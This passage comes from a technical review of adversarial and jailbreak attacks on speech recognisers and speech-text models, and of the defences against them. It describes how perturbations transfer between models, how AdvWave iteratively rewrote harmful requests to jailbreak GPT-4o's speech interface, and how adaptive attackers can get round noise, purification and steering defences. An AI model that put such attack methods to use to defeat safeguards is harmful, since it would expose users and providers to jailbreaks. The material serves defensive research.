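The rest of TransferBreaker is meant to close the gap in the constructed example. A better-informed attacker could apply the same defence to a copy of the base model, using other recordings, and attack that copy instead. To prepare for this, the developer computes about half of the training perturbations from a mixture of the base model's gradient and the gradient of the model in training. The base model's gradient dominates the early steps, and the two have equal weight by the last step. These perturbations tend to work on both models, so they are the kind most likely to transfer.

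There is also a penalty on the model's internal representation. The complete training loss is

loss(x) + 4 · loss(x + δ) + 2.5 · D,

where D is the average squared difference between the new model's representation of the perturbed recording and the base model's representation of the clean one. Without this penalty, the word error rate under attacks from the base model rose from 28.4% to 31.4% in the same nine combinations.

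| Perturbations used in training | Attack from the base model | Attack from the attacker's defended copy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 23% | 57% |
| Base model, plus standard adversarial fine-tuning | 29% | 45% |
| TransferBreaker | 24% | 43% |

*Average word error rates for three models in Polish and Portuguese, calculated from Nafez and colleagues' results.*

The 27.8% figure therefore applies to an attacker who uses the public model unmodified. The protection is much weaker against an attacker who knows the defence and has suitable recordings, and TransferBreaker's advantage over the simpler combination is then only about two points. TransferBreaker also reduces accuracy on clean speech, where the fully trained models had an error rate of 18.9%, compared with 16.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

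### Changing features instead of samples

The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* needs only Whisper-small, and the researchers tried the results on larger, smaller and quite different recognisers. They start from the idea that a perturbation of individual samples fits the surrogate's gradients too closely. Their attack changes more general features of the speech:

x′ = V( E(x) + δ ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖E(x)‖.

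E is WavLM, an encoder trained on speech without transcripts, and V is a vocoder that turns WavLM's vectors back into sound. The attack keeps both fixed and adjusts δ for 50 steps to make the correct transcript less probable under Whisper-small. The loss also penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring vectors and unusual energy at high frequencies.

| Recogniser | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Whisper-small (the surrogate) | 75.4% |
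| Whisper-large | 53.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 42.1% |
| HuBERT | 39.8% |

*English audiobook recordings, from *Beyond Waveform Robustness*.*

Whisper-small's word error rate was 4.8% on clean speech. Sending the speech through WavLM and the vocoder without attacking the transcript raised it only to 6.6%, so reconstruction alone doesn't explain the failures on that model. The researchers report no such control for the other recognisers.

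Attacks on the waveform transferred less well. Across the black-box models, the new attack caused an error rate that was on average 26.6 percentage points higher than the strongest older attack did. Most of the older attacks barely changed the error rates of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Those two recognisers may be a weaker test of transfer for the new attack, because it changes the features of a similar self-supervised encoder.

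An attack on features could also succeed by changing the words people hear, which would be an ordinary edit. This is unlikely, because ten volunteers transcribed the attacked speech with a word error rate of 5.5%. They heard no difference between the clean and attacked versions in 86% of pairs, and no marked distortion in 92% of attacked recordings played alone.

The researchers then added defences to Whisper-small while still computing every attack on the undefended version:

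| Defence | No attack | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training, four versions | 5.7–5.9% | 8.1–9.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 67.2–71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure, which removes noise with a diffusion model | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 70.9% |
| PVP Vote, a voting defence | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

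*Word error rates on English speech, from *Beyond Waveform Robustness*.*

VMI-FGSM is a gradient attack on the waveform, designed to transfer better between models. Ordinary PGD appears harmless against adversarially trained models, but VMI-FGSM still causes errors in about a third of words. A defender who tested only with PGD would therefore overestimate how much protection adversarial training gives.

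The feature attack keeps most of its effect under adversarial training, filtering and AudioPure. Its lead over VMI-FGSM is less than two points under WaveGuard and negligible under voting. None of these defences was designed for this attack. Adversarial training on examples from a vocoder might give better protection, but the researchers didn't try it. They also didn't test the attack on commercial services or speech-text models.

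### Perturbations that do not affect Whisper

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, found a case where transfer fails almost completely. Their attack runs while someone is speaking. A language model predicts the next words from the first few seconds of speech, and a neural network uses the audio and the prediction to produce a three-second perturbation. The perturbation has a tenth of the speech's amplitude and is designed only to make the transcript wrong.

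They trained the network to attack either wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT. Both take the raw waveform and use connectionist temporal classification (CTC) to predict characters moment by moment. Whisper takes a spectrogram, and its decoder generates the transcript one token at a time, using the tokens it has already generated.

| Surrogate | Errors on the surrogate | Errors on the other CTC recogniser | Errors on Whisper-small |
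|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 21.4% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| HuBERT | 19.2% | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| No attack | about 2% | about 2% | about 4% |

*Word error rates over whole recordings, averaged over twelve timings of the attack, from Xie and colleagues; the averages in the surrogate column are calculated from their results.*

Roughly half of the effect transferred between the CTC recognisers, but almost none transferred to Whisper. Even within the three perturbed seconds, Whisper's median word error rate was zero for every timing.

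Xie and colleagues checked whether some part of their attack was to blame. They replaced the language model's guess with a transcript of the words actually spoken, changed the surrogate, and tried a single universal perturbation instead of the network. The universal perturbation raised HuBERT's word error rate to 8.5%, but none of these variants had much effect on Whisper. The researchers therefore attribute the failure to Whisper's design and offer several explanations:

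- The decoder can use context to correct a stretch of corrupted sound.
- The spectrogram and Whisper's word fragments differ from the raw waveform and single characters of the CTC models, so a perturbation fitted to those models has no direct counterpart.
- The encoder takes in 30 seconds at once, including the clean speech on both sides of the perturbed part.
- Whisper's large store of transcribed training speech may make its features less sensitive to local distortion.

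The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Whisper differs from the CTC models in all four respects. The experiment also doesn't include a version of the attack trained on Whisper itself, so it isn't clear whether the perturbations fail to transfer or whether a three-second perturbation from such a network would have little effect on Whisper even if the network were trained on it. Olivier and Raj's attacks with full access to Whisper raised its error rate with much quieter perturbations, but each perturbation covered the whole recording and was fitted to it.

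Attacks can transfer between designs in the opposite direction, as the feature attack did from Whisper-small to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, producing error rates of about 40%. That attack also changes the whole recording and works on features instead of samples, and either difference could explain why it transferred.

A speech-text model built on Whisper's encoder keeps the spectrogram input and 30-second window but replaces Whisper's decoder with a language model. Since a language model can also use context, such a model may share Whisper's resistance to perturbations crafted on CTC recognisers, but Xie and colleagues didn't test one.

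### Jailbreaks between speech-text models

Peri and colleagues tested transfer among the four speech-text models they had trained. They took the perturbed recordings that had jailbroken one model and gave them unchanged to the other three.

| Victim | Success of transferred perturbations | Success of random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, both versions | 0–6.0% | 0.3–2.8% |
| Mistral | 14.2–19.5% | 2.7–3.4% |
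| Mistral, extra safety training | 6.6–11.9% | 5.0–7.3% |

*Lowest and highest rates, from Peri and colleagues.*

The paper's abstract gives an average transfer success rate of 10%, although the twelve individual rates average 8%. Both figures are far below the 93% or more that the attack achieved with full access. Transferred perturbations clearly beat random noise only on the Mistral model without extra safety training.

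Transfer success depended more on the victim model than on the surrogate. Perturbations from a Flan-T5 model worked on the ordinary Mistral model up to 17.8% of the time, almost as often as those from a closely related Mistral model with extra safety training (19.5%).

Peri and colleagues trained all four models on similar data with the same frozen encoder, so they call this a grey-box setting. Yet most of the perturbations failed, whereas Ziv and colleagues' attack on an encoder succeeded on most recordings. Ziv and colleagues made the encoder's output resemble its output for another sentence, which any language model trained with that encoder should be able to interpret. Peri and colleagues instead followed gradients through the whole model, so their perturbations could exploit details of one adapter and one language model.

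Loudness probably also contributed. Peri and colleagues' perturbations were at most a twentieth of the size Ziv and colleagues allowed, and each attack stopped at its first success, which leaves little margin for success on a different model. The average of 8% to 10% may therefore underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve with louder perturbations or by computing them on several surrogates at once, neither of which Peri and colleagues tested.

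Perturbations from the two Flan-T5 models were also tried on SpeechGPT, which has a different encoder and a token lookup. They succeeded on 6.3% and 10.4% of the 158 recordings that SpeechGPT had originally answered safely and relevantly. Random noise succeeded on 20.3% at 30 dB and 22.2% at 60 dB, so it seems to be about twice as effective as the more successful set of perturbations.

Random noise had three attempts per recording at each volume, which could explain much of that difference. If the attempts were independent, rates of 20.3% and 22.2% would correspond to about 7% and 8% per attempt, close to the rates for the transferred perturbations. The most likely explanation is that the perturbations acted on SpeechGPT like any other faint noise, giving it another chance to make a mistake, which it did fairly often.

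### How AdvWave broke GPT-4o's speech interface

Kang and colleagues report near-perfect success against the speech interface of GPT-4o, a commercial model. They used the black-box version of AdvWave, which adds no computed signal to the audio, so the attack did not transfer a perturbation.

The method changes the wording of the harmful request. A language model rewrites it, for example as a role-play or in a more persuasive tone, and OpenAI's speech synthesiser reads the new version aloud. GPT-4o answers, a judge model scores the reply, and the language model uses the score to rewrite the request again. The researchers needed fewer than 30 queries per request.

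| Input to GPT-4o | Replies with no stock refusal phrase | Replies judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Request read aloud | 16.4% | 8.2% |
| AutoDAN text jailbreak read aloud | 50.3% | 47.0% |
| Requests rewritten by AdvWave | 89.1% | 99.4% |

*Averages over eleven categories of harmful request, from Kang and colleagues.*

The 99.4% rate exceeds 89.1% because the judge classified some replies as harmful even though they contained a stock refusal phrase. Those classifications may be correct, since a character in a role-play can say "I'm sorry" without the model refusing. But if the same judge guided the rewriting and measured the final result, the method would have favoured replies that this judge tends to misclassify as harmful, and 99.4% would be too high.

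The AutoDAN row describes a different kind of transfer attack, because the researchers computed the text on an open language model. The attack transfers through its wording, which any system that understands speech can receive, whatever its encoder.

Kang and colleagues also tested transfer directly by optimising recordings on SpeechGPT and playing them to GPT-4o. They report a low success rate. SpeechGPT was an unpromising surrogate because the attack chooses sounds that produce particular tokens in SpeechGPT's own codebook, and there is no reason to expect GPT-4o to use the same one. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether perturbations would transfer from a model more similar to the commercial target.

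Chen, Wang and colleagues say that many providers publish their models or close variants. If so, some attackers may have access to a model closely related to their target. For those providers, the results on fine-tuned recognisers are a better guide to whether an attack will transfer than the failure on GPT-4o, although they cover only attacks that cause wrong transcripts.

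## Can noise, denoising or other input processing stop the attacks?

A defender can process every recording before it reaches the model, for example by adding random noise or filtering noise out. This requires no retraining, and it stops most perturbations fitted to a single recording if the attacker didn't expect the processing. An attacker who includes the processing in the gradient computation does much better, but researchers have rarely tested such attacks on speech-text models.

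### How noise weakens a perturbation

Peri and colleagues propose a defence called noise flooding, which adds white noise, a steady hiss with equal energy at all frequencies, to every recording. They reason that the speech encoder tolerates random noise, while the noise drowns out the perturbation. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 24 dB, the noise has about a sixteenth of the speech's amplitude. A perturbation at 60 dB has a thousandth, so the noise has about 63 times the perturbation's amplitude.

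The loudness of added noise can't by itself explain why it weakens the attack. In the worked example, the log-odds of agreement depend linearly on the samples, so the perturbation adds 4.0 to the log-odds with or without noise. Noise 63 times as strong as the perturbation would typically shift them by only about 0.9, in either direction. But a real front-end takes a logarithm, which is not linear, so noise can weaken the perturbation's effect.

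In the earlier example, an in-phase perturbation of 0.001 raised the energy by 21% at a frequency where the speech had an amplitude of 0.01. If the defender adds noise with an amplitude of 0.063, the energy is about 40 times as high, and the same perturbation raises it by only 0.5% on average. Any one draw of noise can add or subtract about 3 percentage points, but the attacker can't predict which. Where the speech has an amplitude of 1, the noise hardly changes the perturbation's effect. Noise flooding therefore removes most of the attacker's influence over pauses and quiet frequencies, but little of it in loud passages.

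### SpeechGuard's test

Peri and colleagues added noise at four levels to the recordings that they had attacked.

| Model | No noise | 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, no transcription training | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flan-T5 | 90.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Mistral | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Mistral, extra safety training | 93.9% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

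*Attack success rates from Peri and colleagues.*

Even the faintest noise, at only 1.3 to 2.5 times the amplitude of the average perturbation, stopped most attacks. This suggests that the perturbations were fragile, probably because each attack ended as soon as it succeeded.

Some of the remaining successes may come from the noise itself, since random noise alone occasionally jailbroke these models. It did so more often on SpeechGPT. Peri and colleagues didn't test noise flooding on that model, and the defence might do more harm than good there. Each time a user repeats a refused request, the defence also adds new random noise.

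To measure how noise affects helpfulness, Peri and colleagues asked three of the models 100 harmless questions in a synthetic voice. Noise at 30 dB reduced the share of helpful answers from 42% to 30% on Flan-T5, from 79% to 71% on Mistral, and from 81% to 69% on the Mistral model with extra safety training. Noise at 60 dB reduced the shares to 35%, 70% and 73%. The losses range from 7 to 12 percentage points, and Flan-T5 lost more than a quarter of its helpful answers at 30 dB. Surprisingly, the 60 dB noise reduced helpfulness almost as much as the 30 dB noise, though it has about a thirtieth of the amplitude. With only 100 questions, chance may account for part of the loss. They didn't measure helpfulness at 24 dB.

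### An attacker who expects the noise

An attacker who knows about noise flooding can prepare for it by averaging the loss over random draws of the noise, the same approach used for playback through the air.

Peri and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on one model, the Flan-T5 model with transcription training, protected by noise at 24 dB. They again allowed 100 steps, but made each ten times as large as before. The attack succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 90.9% without the defence. The average signal-to-perturbation ratio fell from 60 dB to 10 dB, so the perturbation had about a third of the amplitude of the speech and five times that of the noise.

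The noise therefore forced the attacker to be much louder, which is a serious obstacle only if someone else will hear the recording.

The 68% figure may be too low, because success was still rising between 50 and 100 steps. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more steps might do better. They also don't say whether they averaged the gradient over several draws of noise. If they used one draw per step, the gradient was less reliable than an average would have been. But the figure may instead be too high, because the attack stopped at the first unsafe reply. If the software drew new noise at each step, a lucky draw could have ended the attack with a perturbation that would usually fail. The paper doesn't report running the finished recordings again with fresh noise, which would show how often this happened.

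### What noise does to Qwen2-Audio

Djanibekov and colleagues tested white noise and a denoiser on Qwen2-Audio. They measured the effect on its transcripts of audiobooks and on its open-ended answers about speech, music and other sounds. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Processing | Attacks stopped | Word error rate, clear speech | Word error rate, harder speech | Answer quality |
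|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 6.77 |
| Denoiser | 99.2% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 6.28 |
| White noise, level 0.02 | 97.6% | 7.3% | 21.3% | 5.96 |
| White noise, level 0.06 | 98.6% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 5.47 |
| White noise, level 0.10 | 95.9% | 27.9% | 58.1% | 5.25 |

*From Djanibekov and colleagues. Without processing, 20.5% of the attacks failed anyway.*

To measure the share of attacks stopped, the researchers searched the model's replies for stock phrases. Meaningless replies count as safe, so a defence can score well by making the model mishear the request. Even so, the loudest noise stopped slightly fewer attacks than the quietest, while almost quadrupling the word error rate on clear speech. The researchers tested no noise level below 0.02, so quieter noise might have given the same protection with fewer word errors.

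### Why the two papers disagree about noise

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri and colleagues conclude that noise is a viable defence with minimal effect on usefulness, but in *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov and colleagues conclude that it damages the model too much. They probably disagree mostly because they tested different noise levels. If the speech has an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.05 and the level in *SPIRIT* is the peak of uniformly distributed noise, the three levels in *SPIRIT* correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of roughly 13, 3 and −1 dB. The loudest noise in *SpeechGuard* was at 24 dB, so even the quietest noise in *SPIRIT* would have had more than three times its amplitude.

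The tasks also differ. Every wrong word counts as an error in a transcript, but a model can often answer a question correctly after mishearing part of it. On question answering, the two papers' results are more alike than their conclusions. The quietest noise in *SPIRIT* lowered answer quality by 12%, and noise at 30 dB in *SpeechGuard* lowered the better Mistral model's share of helpful answers by 15%. These measures are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that noise harmed one team's model far more than the other's.

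The models may also tolerate noise differently. Peri and colleagues' transcription training included recordings with background noise, and they expect that more such training would reduce the drawbacks of their defence. Whisper's word error rate never exceeded 4% on Djanibekov and colleagues' spoken requests at the loudest noise level, whereas Qwen2-Audio's reached 28% on clear audiobooks. The requests were short sentences in synthetic voices, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to the model.

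### Removing noise instead

A denoiser typically estimates the background level at each frequency and turns down anything that doesn't rise above it. Djanibekov and colleagues used one from research on animal calls. It stopped more attacks than white noise did and caused far fewer transcription errors, though answer quality still fell from 6.77 to 6.28. They think it smooths away sounds the model needs, and they prefer a defence that replaces some of the model's internal activations.

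The paper didn't test an attacker who knows about the denoiser. It argues that because its defences withstand a highly capable attacker, who can compute gradients through the target model, they would also withstand weaker ones. But those gradients came from the undefended model. An attacker could include the denoiser in the attack by rewriting it in differentiable form or by using the straight-through estimator, which worked against simple filters in *WaveGuard*.

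Gupta and colleagues' universal segments and Sadasivan and colleagues' original noise files mostly survived denoising, even though the attackers had not designed them to. Those attacks were louder, or had to work across many recordings or distortions. Each perturbation in *SPIRIT* had to work on only one undistorted recording, so the 99% figure probably comes from an easy case for the denoiser.

### Purification with a diffusion model

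A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn noise into realistic sound by removing a little noise at a time. AudioPure, the defence that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, introduced, uses such a network to clean recordings. It first mixes the attacked recording x′ with random noise z:

noisy recording = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z,

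where a is slightly below 1. The network then removes the noise step by step. It has learned what ordinary speech sounds like, so it tends to rebuild the speech without the perturbation.

Wu and colleagues tested the purifier on a classifier that recognises the ten spoken digits. In two of the attacks, the attacker knew the defence and computed gradients through the whole purifier, using up to 100 steps of PGD. One of these limited the change to each sample of the waveform to 0.002, and the other limited the perturbation's total energy. In a third attack, the attacker had no gradients and could only send queries.

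| Defence | No attack | Limit on each sample | Limit on total energy | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Simple smoothing, downsampling and filters | 99–100% | 1% | 0% | 16–24% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

*Share of digits recognised correctly, from Wu and colleagues.*

The simple methods gave no protection against an attacker with access to the model's gradients. AudioPure did best against both gradient attacks. According to the paper's abstract, AudioPure also outperforms existing methods against black-box attacks, but adversarial training did better against the black-box query attack.

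The defender has to choose how much noise to add. The next table shows accuracy under a shorter attack of ten PGD steps:

| Noise steps before cleaning | Perturbation budget 0.002 | Perturbation budget 0.016 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0% |
| 1 | 94% | 0% |
| 3 | 89% | 53% |
| 5 | 84% | 69% |
| 10 | 67% | 63% |

*From Wu and colleagues.*

Covering a loud perturbation takes more noise, which also removes more of the speech. AudioPure uses three steps by default. Cleaning the spectrogram was less effective than cleaning the waveform, and accuracy fell to 71% and 49% under the two full gradient attacks.

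Recognising digits is much easier than recognising general speech, because the purifier only has to preserve enough sound to tell ten words apart. According to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a later method, WavePurifier, extends purification to longer recordings by working in a hierarchy of stages. But WavePurifier was less effective than AudioPure when *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested them on whole sentences.

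In those tests, the perturbations were meant to protect people's voices from cloning, and the cloner used AudioPure to remove them. Fewer than 20% of cloned sentences normally passed speaker verification when the perturbations were present. After AudioPure, an average of 59.7% passed one of the two verification systems. The purified speech sounded muffled and contained obvious artefacts. Part of the perturbation survived when AudioPure used few diffusion steps, but using many made different people's voices more alike.

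Fan and colleagues also computed perturbations with knowledge of the purifier, in one version using the straight-through estimator for it. Averaging over as many as 15 random draws made little difference, as Wu and colleagues had found with digits. This could mean that purification is hard to defeat, or that the gradients were poor. Fan and colleagues note that gradients can vanish or explode through many diffusion steps, and the straight-through estimator is a rough approximation.

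Attackers don't always need gradients through a purifier to get past it. The feature attack from *Beyond Waveform Robustness* lost little of its effect under AudioPure, and a diffusion model barely weakened CrossFire, though neither attack was designed to counter purification.

AudioPure also uses the same number of noise steps for every recording. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes a method that estimates a suitable noise level for each one. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification* adjusts the strength of purification based on a deepfake detector's response. A speech-text model would need some other signal to set the level. Cleaning every recording adds computing time, which Wu and colleagues list as AudioPure's main limitation.

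### What randomised smoothing can guarantee

All the results so far come from particular attacks, and a better attack could change them. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee. The defender makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If the perturbation is small compared with the noise, noisy copies of the attacked recording are much like noisy copies of the original, so an answer that had a clear majority on the original will still have a majority after the attack.

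Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of noisy copies of the recording that give the majority answer. No perturbation can change the majority if

√( Σ δᵢ² ) < σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A share of 84% gives 1, and 97.7% gives 2. In practice, the defender has to estimate p from a sample and use a cautious lower bound.

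Noise flooding is a simplified version of this with a single copy, as Peri and colleagues explain. With one copy there is no vote, and therefore no guarantee. The formula shows what the full method could achieve on a five-second recording with noise at 24 dB:

| Perturbation | Its size √(Σδᵢ²), in multiples of σ | Share of copies that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 68 dB | 1.8 | 96% |
| 62 dB | 3.6 | 99.98% |
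| 40 dB | 45 | Practically impossible |
| 10 dB | 1,400 | Practically impossible |

*Calculated from the formula, for 80,000 samples.*

Noise at this level could give a guarantee only against perturbations as faint as those in *SpeechGuard*'s original attack. Covering a perturbation at 40 dB with 96% agreement would require noise about 25 times as strong, which would be louder than the speech. The problem is worse for longer recordings, because the perturbation's size grows with the number of samples while σ stays the same.

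Wu and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each recording to compute guarantees for spoken digits. The noise was very strong, with a standard deviation of 0.5 or 1.0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the diffusion model cleaned each copy in a single step. With the weaker noise, the system recognised 45% of digits correctly. For 40% of digits, they could guarantee that no perturbation of size 0.25 or less would change the answer. In a one-second recording, that is equivalent to changing every sample by about 0.002. Without the diffusion model, the guaranteed share was 21%, or 39% if the classifier had been trained on noisy recordings. AudioPure's 84% accuracy under attack is for perturbations of almost the same size, so accuracy against the attacks tried so far is much higher than the accuracy that can be guaranteed.

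Smoothing also needs a fixed list of answers to vote on. A speech-text model may word its reply differently for every noisy copy, so no single text is likely to win a majority. A defender could instead take the vote on a property of the reply, such as whether it is a refusal, and have the system refuse whenever most copies produce a refusal. This would guarantee that no perturbation within the limit can change a decision to refuse.

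The guarantee would not show that the model's other replies are safe, because the model might comply with a harmful request even without an attack, and the judge that classifies replies might make mistakes. It also wouldn't cover a reworded request or an added echo, which can change the samples by far more than the limit. The computation required is another obstacle, since a speech-text model would have to generate at least the beginning of a reply for every copy.

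### A protective signal in chosen frequency bands

Feng and colleagues distinguish defences that try to remove a perturbation from a newer approach that adds a signal to trigger the model's own safety behaviour. Their example of the newer approach is *ALMGuard* (Jin and colleagues, 2025). Jin and colleagues assume that safety-trained models have "safety shortcuts", sensitivities to the input that can push the model towards refusing. They search for one universal perturbation that activates these shortcuts and add it to incoming recordings.

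To avoid damaging ordinary speech, *ALMGuard* restricts its signal to mel bands that strongly affect jailbreaks but have little effect on speech understanding. Wang and colleagues use almost the same criterion to choose bands for their universal jailbreak, so the attacker and the defender may compete for the same frequencies. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes *ALMGuard* as masking or monitoring the sensitive bands, which is misleading because the mask determines where the defence adds its signal and doesn't remove those bands from the recording.

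According to the abstract of *ALMGuard*, defences borrowed from older audio attacks or from text jailbreaks are largely ineffective against attacks designed for these models. *SpeechGuard* and *SPIRIT* report better defence results against perturbations fitted to one recording. *ALMGuard*'s claim is easier to accept for jailbreaks that depend on the wording of a request, because noise and denoisers leave the wording intact. A signal that makes refusal more likely could in principle help against both kinds of attack.

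An attacker who has a copy of the protective signal can compensate for it more easily than for random noise, because the signal is the same for every recording. The attacker can include it exactly in the gradient computation, with no averaging. In the worked example, suppose the signal lowers the log-odds of agreement from −3 to −5. The original perturbation, with a budget of 0.001, then raises the probability of agreement to only 27%, instead of 73%. An attacker who computes the perturbation with the signal in place needs a budget of 0.0015 to get back to 73%.

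## Can the model itself, or a separate guard, be made robust?

A developer can alter a model's internal activity while it runs, train the model to withstand perturbations, or put a separate classifier in front of it. Training on perturbed recordings has the best evidence, because researchers ran new attacks on the trained models with full access to them. Compared with ordinary safety training, it lowered the attack's success rate from 52% to 29% on one model and from 92% to 67% on a smaller one. Altering internal activity stopped up to 99% of attacks, but researchers had computed those attacks before they added the defence.

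### Replacing the activations that a perturbation moves

An activation is the number that one neuron in a network produces at one position in the input. Djanibekov and colleagues suspected that perturbations work mainly through a small set of unusually sensitive neurons. To find them, they compared each neuron's activations on a clean recording x and on the attacked version:

sensitivity of neuron i = (1/L) · Σₙ | Aᵢ(xₙ + δₙ) − Aᵢ(xₙ) |,

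where L is the number of positions. They ranked the neurons in either the audio encoder or the language model and altered the most sensitive ones, from 0.1% to 20% of the total. Patching replaces each chosen activation with its value on a clean recording. Bias addition adds 1 to it, and pruning sets it to zero.

| Alteration to Qwen2-Audio | Share of neurons | Attacks stopped | Answer quality (1–10) |
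|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.5% | 6.77 |
| Language model, patching | 5% | 96.3% | 6.80 |
| Language model, patching | 20% | 99.1% | 6.83 |
| Language model, bias addition | 20% | 97.4% | 5.83 |
| Language model, pruning | 20% | 90.4% | 5.64 |
| Encoder, patching | 5% | 99.3% | 6.49 |
| Encoder, bias addition | 0.1% | 100% | 5.97 |
| Encoder, pruning | 1% | 99.6% | 6.49 |

*From Djanibekov and colleagues.*

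Patching the language model gave the best combination of safety and quality. The slight rise in quality from 6.77 to 6.80 is probably due to chance, since the test used only a tenth of the benchmark. Patching 5% of the language model's neurons made transcription slightly less accurate, raising the word error rate on clear speech from 2.6% to 3.2%.

The perfect score for adding a bias to the encoder is misleading. The change raised the word error rate on clear speech to 86%, so the model could hardly recognise speech. The evaluation searches for stock phrases, so it counts such broken output as a successful defence.

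Choosing neurons by sensitivity worked better than choosing them at random, which supports the idea that some neurons matter more than others. However, random choices also worked once they covered enough neurons, so the perturbation's effect isn't confined to a few of them.

### Where the clean values come from

In the security test, the replacement values came from the recording as it was before the attack. A real defender doesn't have that recording, and one who did could give it to the model, which refused all of these requests when there was no attack. The test therefore measures how few neurons have to be restored, but gives little evidence of how the defence would perform in use.

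For the tests of answer quality and transcription, Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement values from a denoised copy, as a real defender would have to. The 96.3% and the 6.80 in the same row of the table therefore describe different versions of the defence. They didn't report how many attacks the realistic version stops. It may well stop fewer than the denoiser alone, which stopped 99.2%, because 95% of the language model's neurons still respond to the perturbed recording. The realistic version probably gives better answers, since it scored 6.80 for answer quality and the denoiser alone scored 6.28.

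The defence also triples the computation for each reply, and the denoiser adds to that. The model probably runs once on the denoised copy, once on the recording as received, and once with the replacements in place.

As in the test of the denoiser, the attacker computed every perturbation on the undefended model. An attacker who knew about the patching would compute gradients through the patched network instead. If N is the denoiser, the activations in that network are

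Aᵢ(N(x + δ)) for the patched neurons, and Aᵢ(x + δ) for the others.

Both depend on the perturbation, so an attacker can compute gradients through both, although they may have to approximate the denoiser's derivative. The attacker could then find a perturbation that acts through the less sensitive neurons, or one that survives denoising and also affects the patched neurons. Resisting recordings made with full access to an earlier version of the model is much easier than resisting an attacker with full access to the defended version.

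### Steering towards refusal

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations to make a particular behaviour more likely. It needs no clean copy of the recording and very little extra computation. But it is hard to find a vector that makes the model refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SARSteer*, first tried two steering methods from text models. One used a vector pointing from the average activation for harmful spoken requests to the average for harmless ones. The other used a vector pointing from harmful requests that the model answered to those it refused. Both methods increased the share of harmful requests that Qwen2-Audio answered, from 52% to 84% and 91%.

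The researchers attribute both failures to a wide separation between harmful and harmless speech inside the model, which they saw in two-dimensional plots of its activations. A simpler explanation for the first vector's failure is that moving a harmful request towards the harmless ones may make the model treat it as harmless and answer it. That can't explain why the second vector failed, since it should have produced more refusals.

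SARSteer takes its vector from text instead. For 100 harmful spoken requests, Lin and colleagues computed the average activation in each layer twice, with and without a sentence of refusal at the end of the written prompt. The difference, v, represents the effect of that sentence. Adding v to every input would also cause refusals of harmless requests, so they used 100 harmless requests to find the ten directions in which activations vary most, and removed those directions from v. If the columns of U are the ten directions, the new activation is

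h′ = h + 0.1 · ( v − U·Uᵀ·v ).

For example, suppose v is (3, 4) and harmless requests differ from one another only along the first axis. The projection removes the 3 and leaves (0, 4), which pushes towards refusal without moving along the first axis.

To test for excessive refusals, the researchers had a language model rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with similar wording. Their balanced score averages the share of harmful requests that the tested model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it doesn't, so a model that refuses everything scores 50%.

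| Defence | Qwen2-Audio, harmful requests answered | Qwen2-Audio, balanced score | Kimi-Audio, harmful requests answered | Kimi-Audio, balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 70.2% | 15.6% | 61.4% |
| Defensive prompt (AdaShield) | 30.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% | 52.6% |
| Defensive prompt (FSD) | 12.0% | 63.2% | 19.6% | 61.2% |
| SARSteer | 10.8% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 88.8% |

*From Lin and colleagues, on spoken versions of the FigStep requests.*

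FSD, a defensive prompt that adds written safety instructions, prevented almost as many harmful answers on Qwen2-Audio as SARSteer did, but the model refused 64% of harmless requests, up from 22%. This increase barely showed up in tests of general ability, because their questions don't resemble harmful ones.

Kimi-Audio's balanced score rose by 27 points, although harmful answers fell by only 6. Part of the gain may come from clearer wording in the model's refusals. The balanced score counts refusals by searching for stock phrases, whereas a language model judges whether an answer is harmful. A model that learns to refuse in stock phrases can therefore score better without becoming safer.

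These results cover spoken requests and jailbreak benchmarks, but not perturbations computed against the steered model. SARSteer adds the same vector to every input, so an attacker with a copy of the model can compensate for it, just as they can for ALMGuard's fixed protective signal.

### Steering towards the user's instruction

A refusal vector can't help when the attacker's instruction is harmless, such as an order to mention an advertisement. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of attack, in which a third party hides an instruction in a recording, image or video that a user asks a model to analyse. The defence is meant to keep the model on the user's task.

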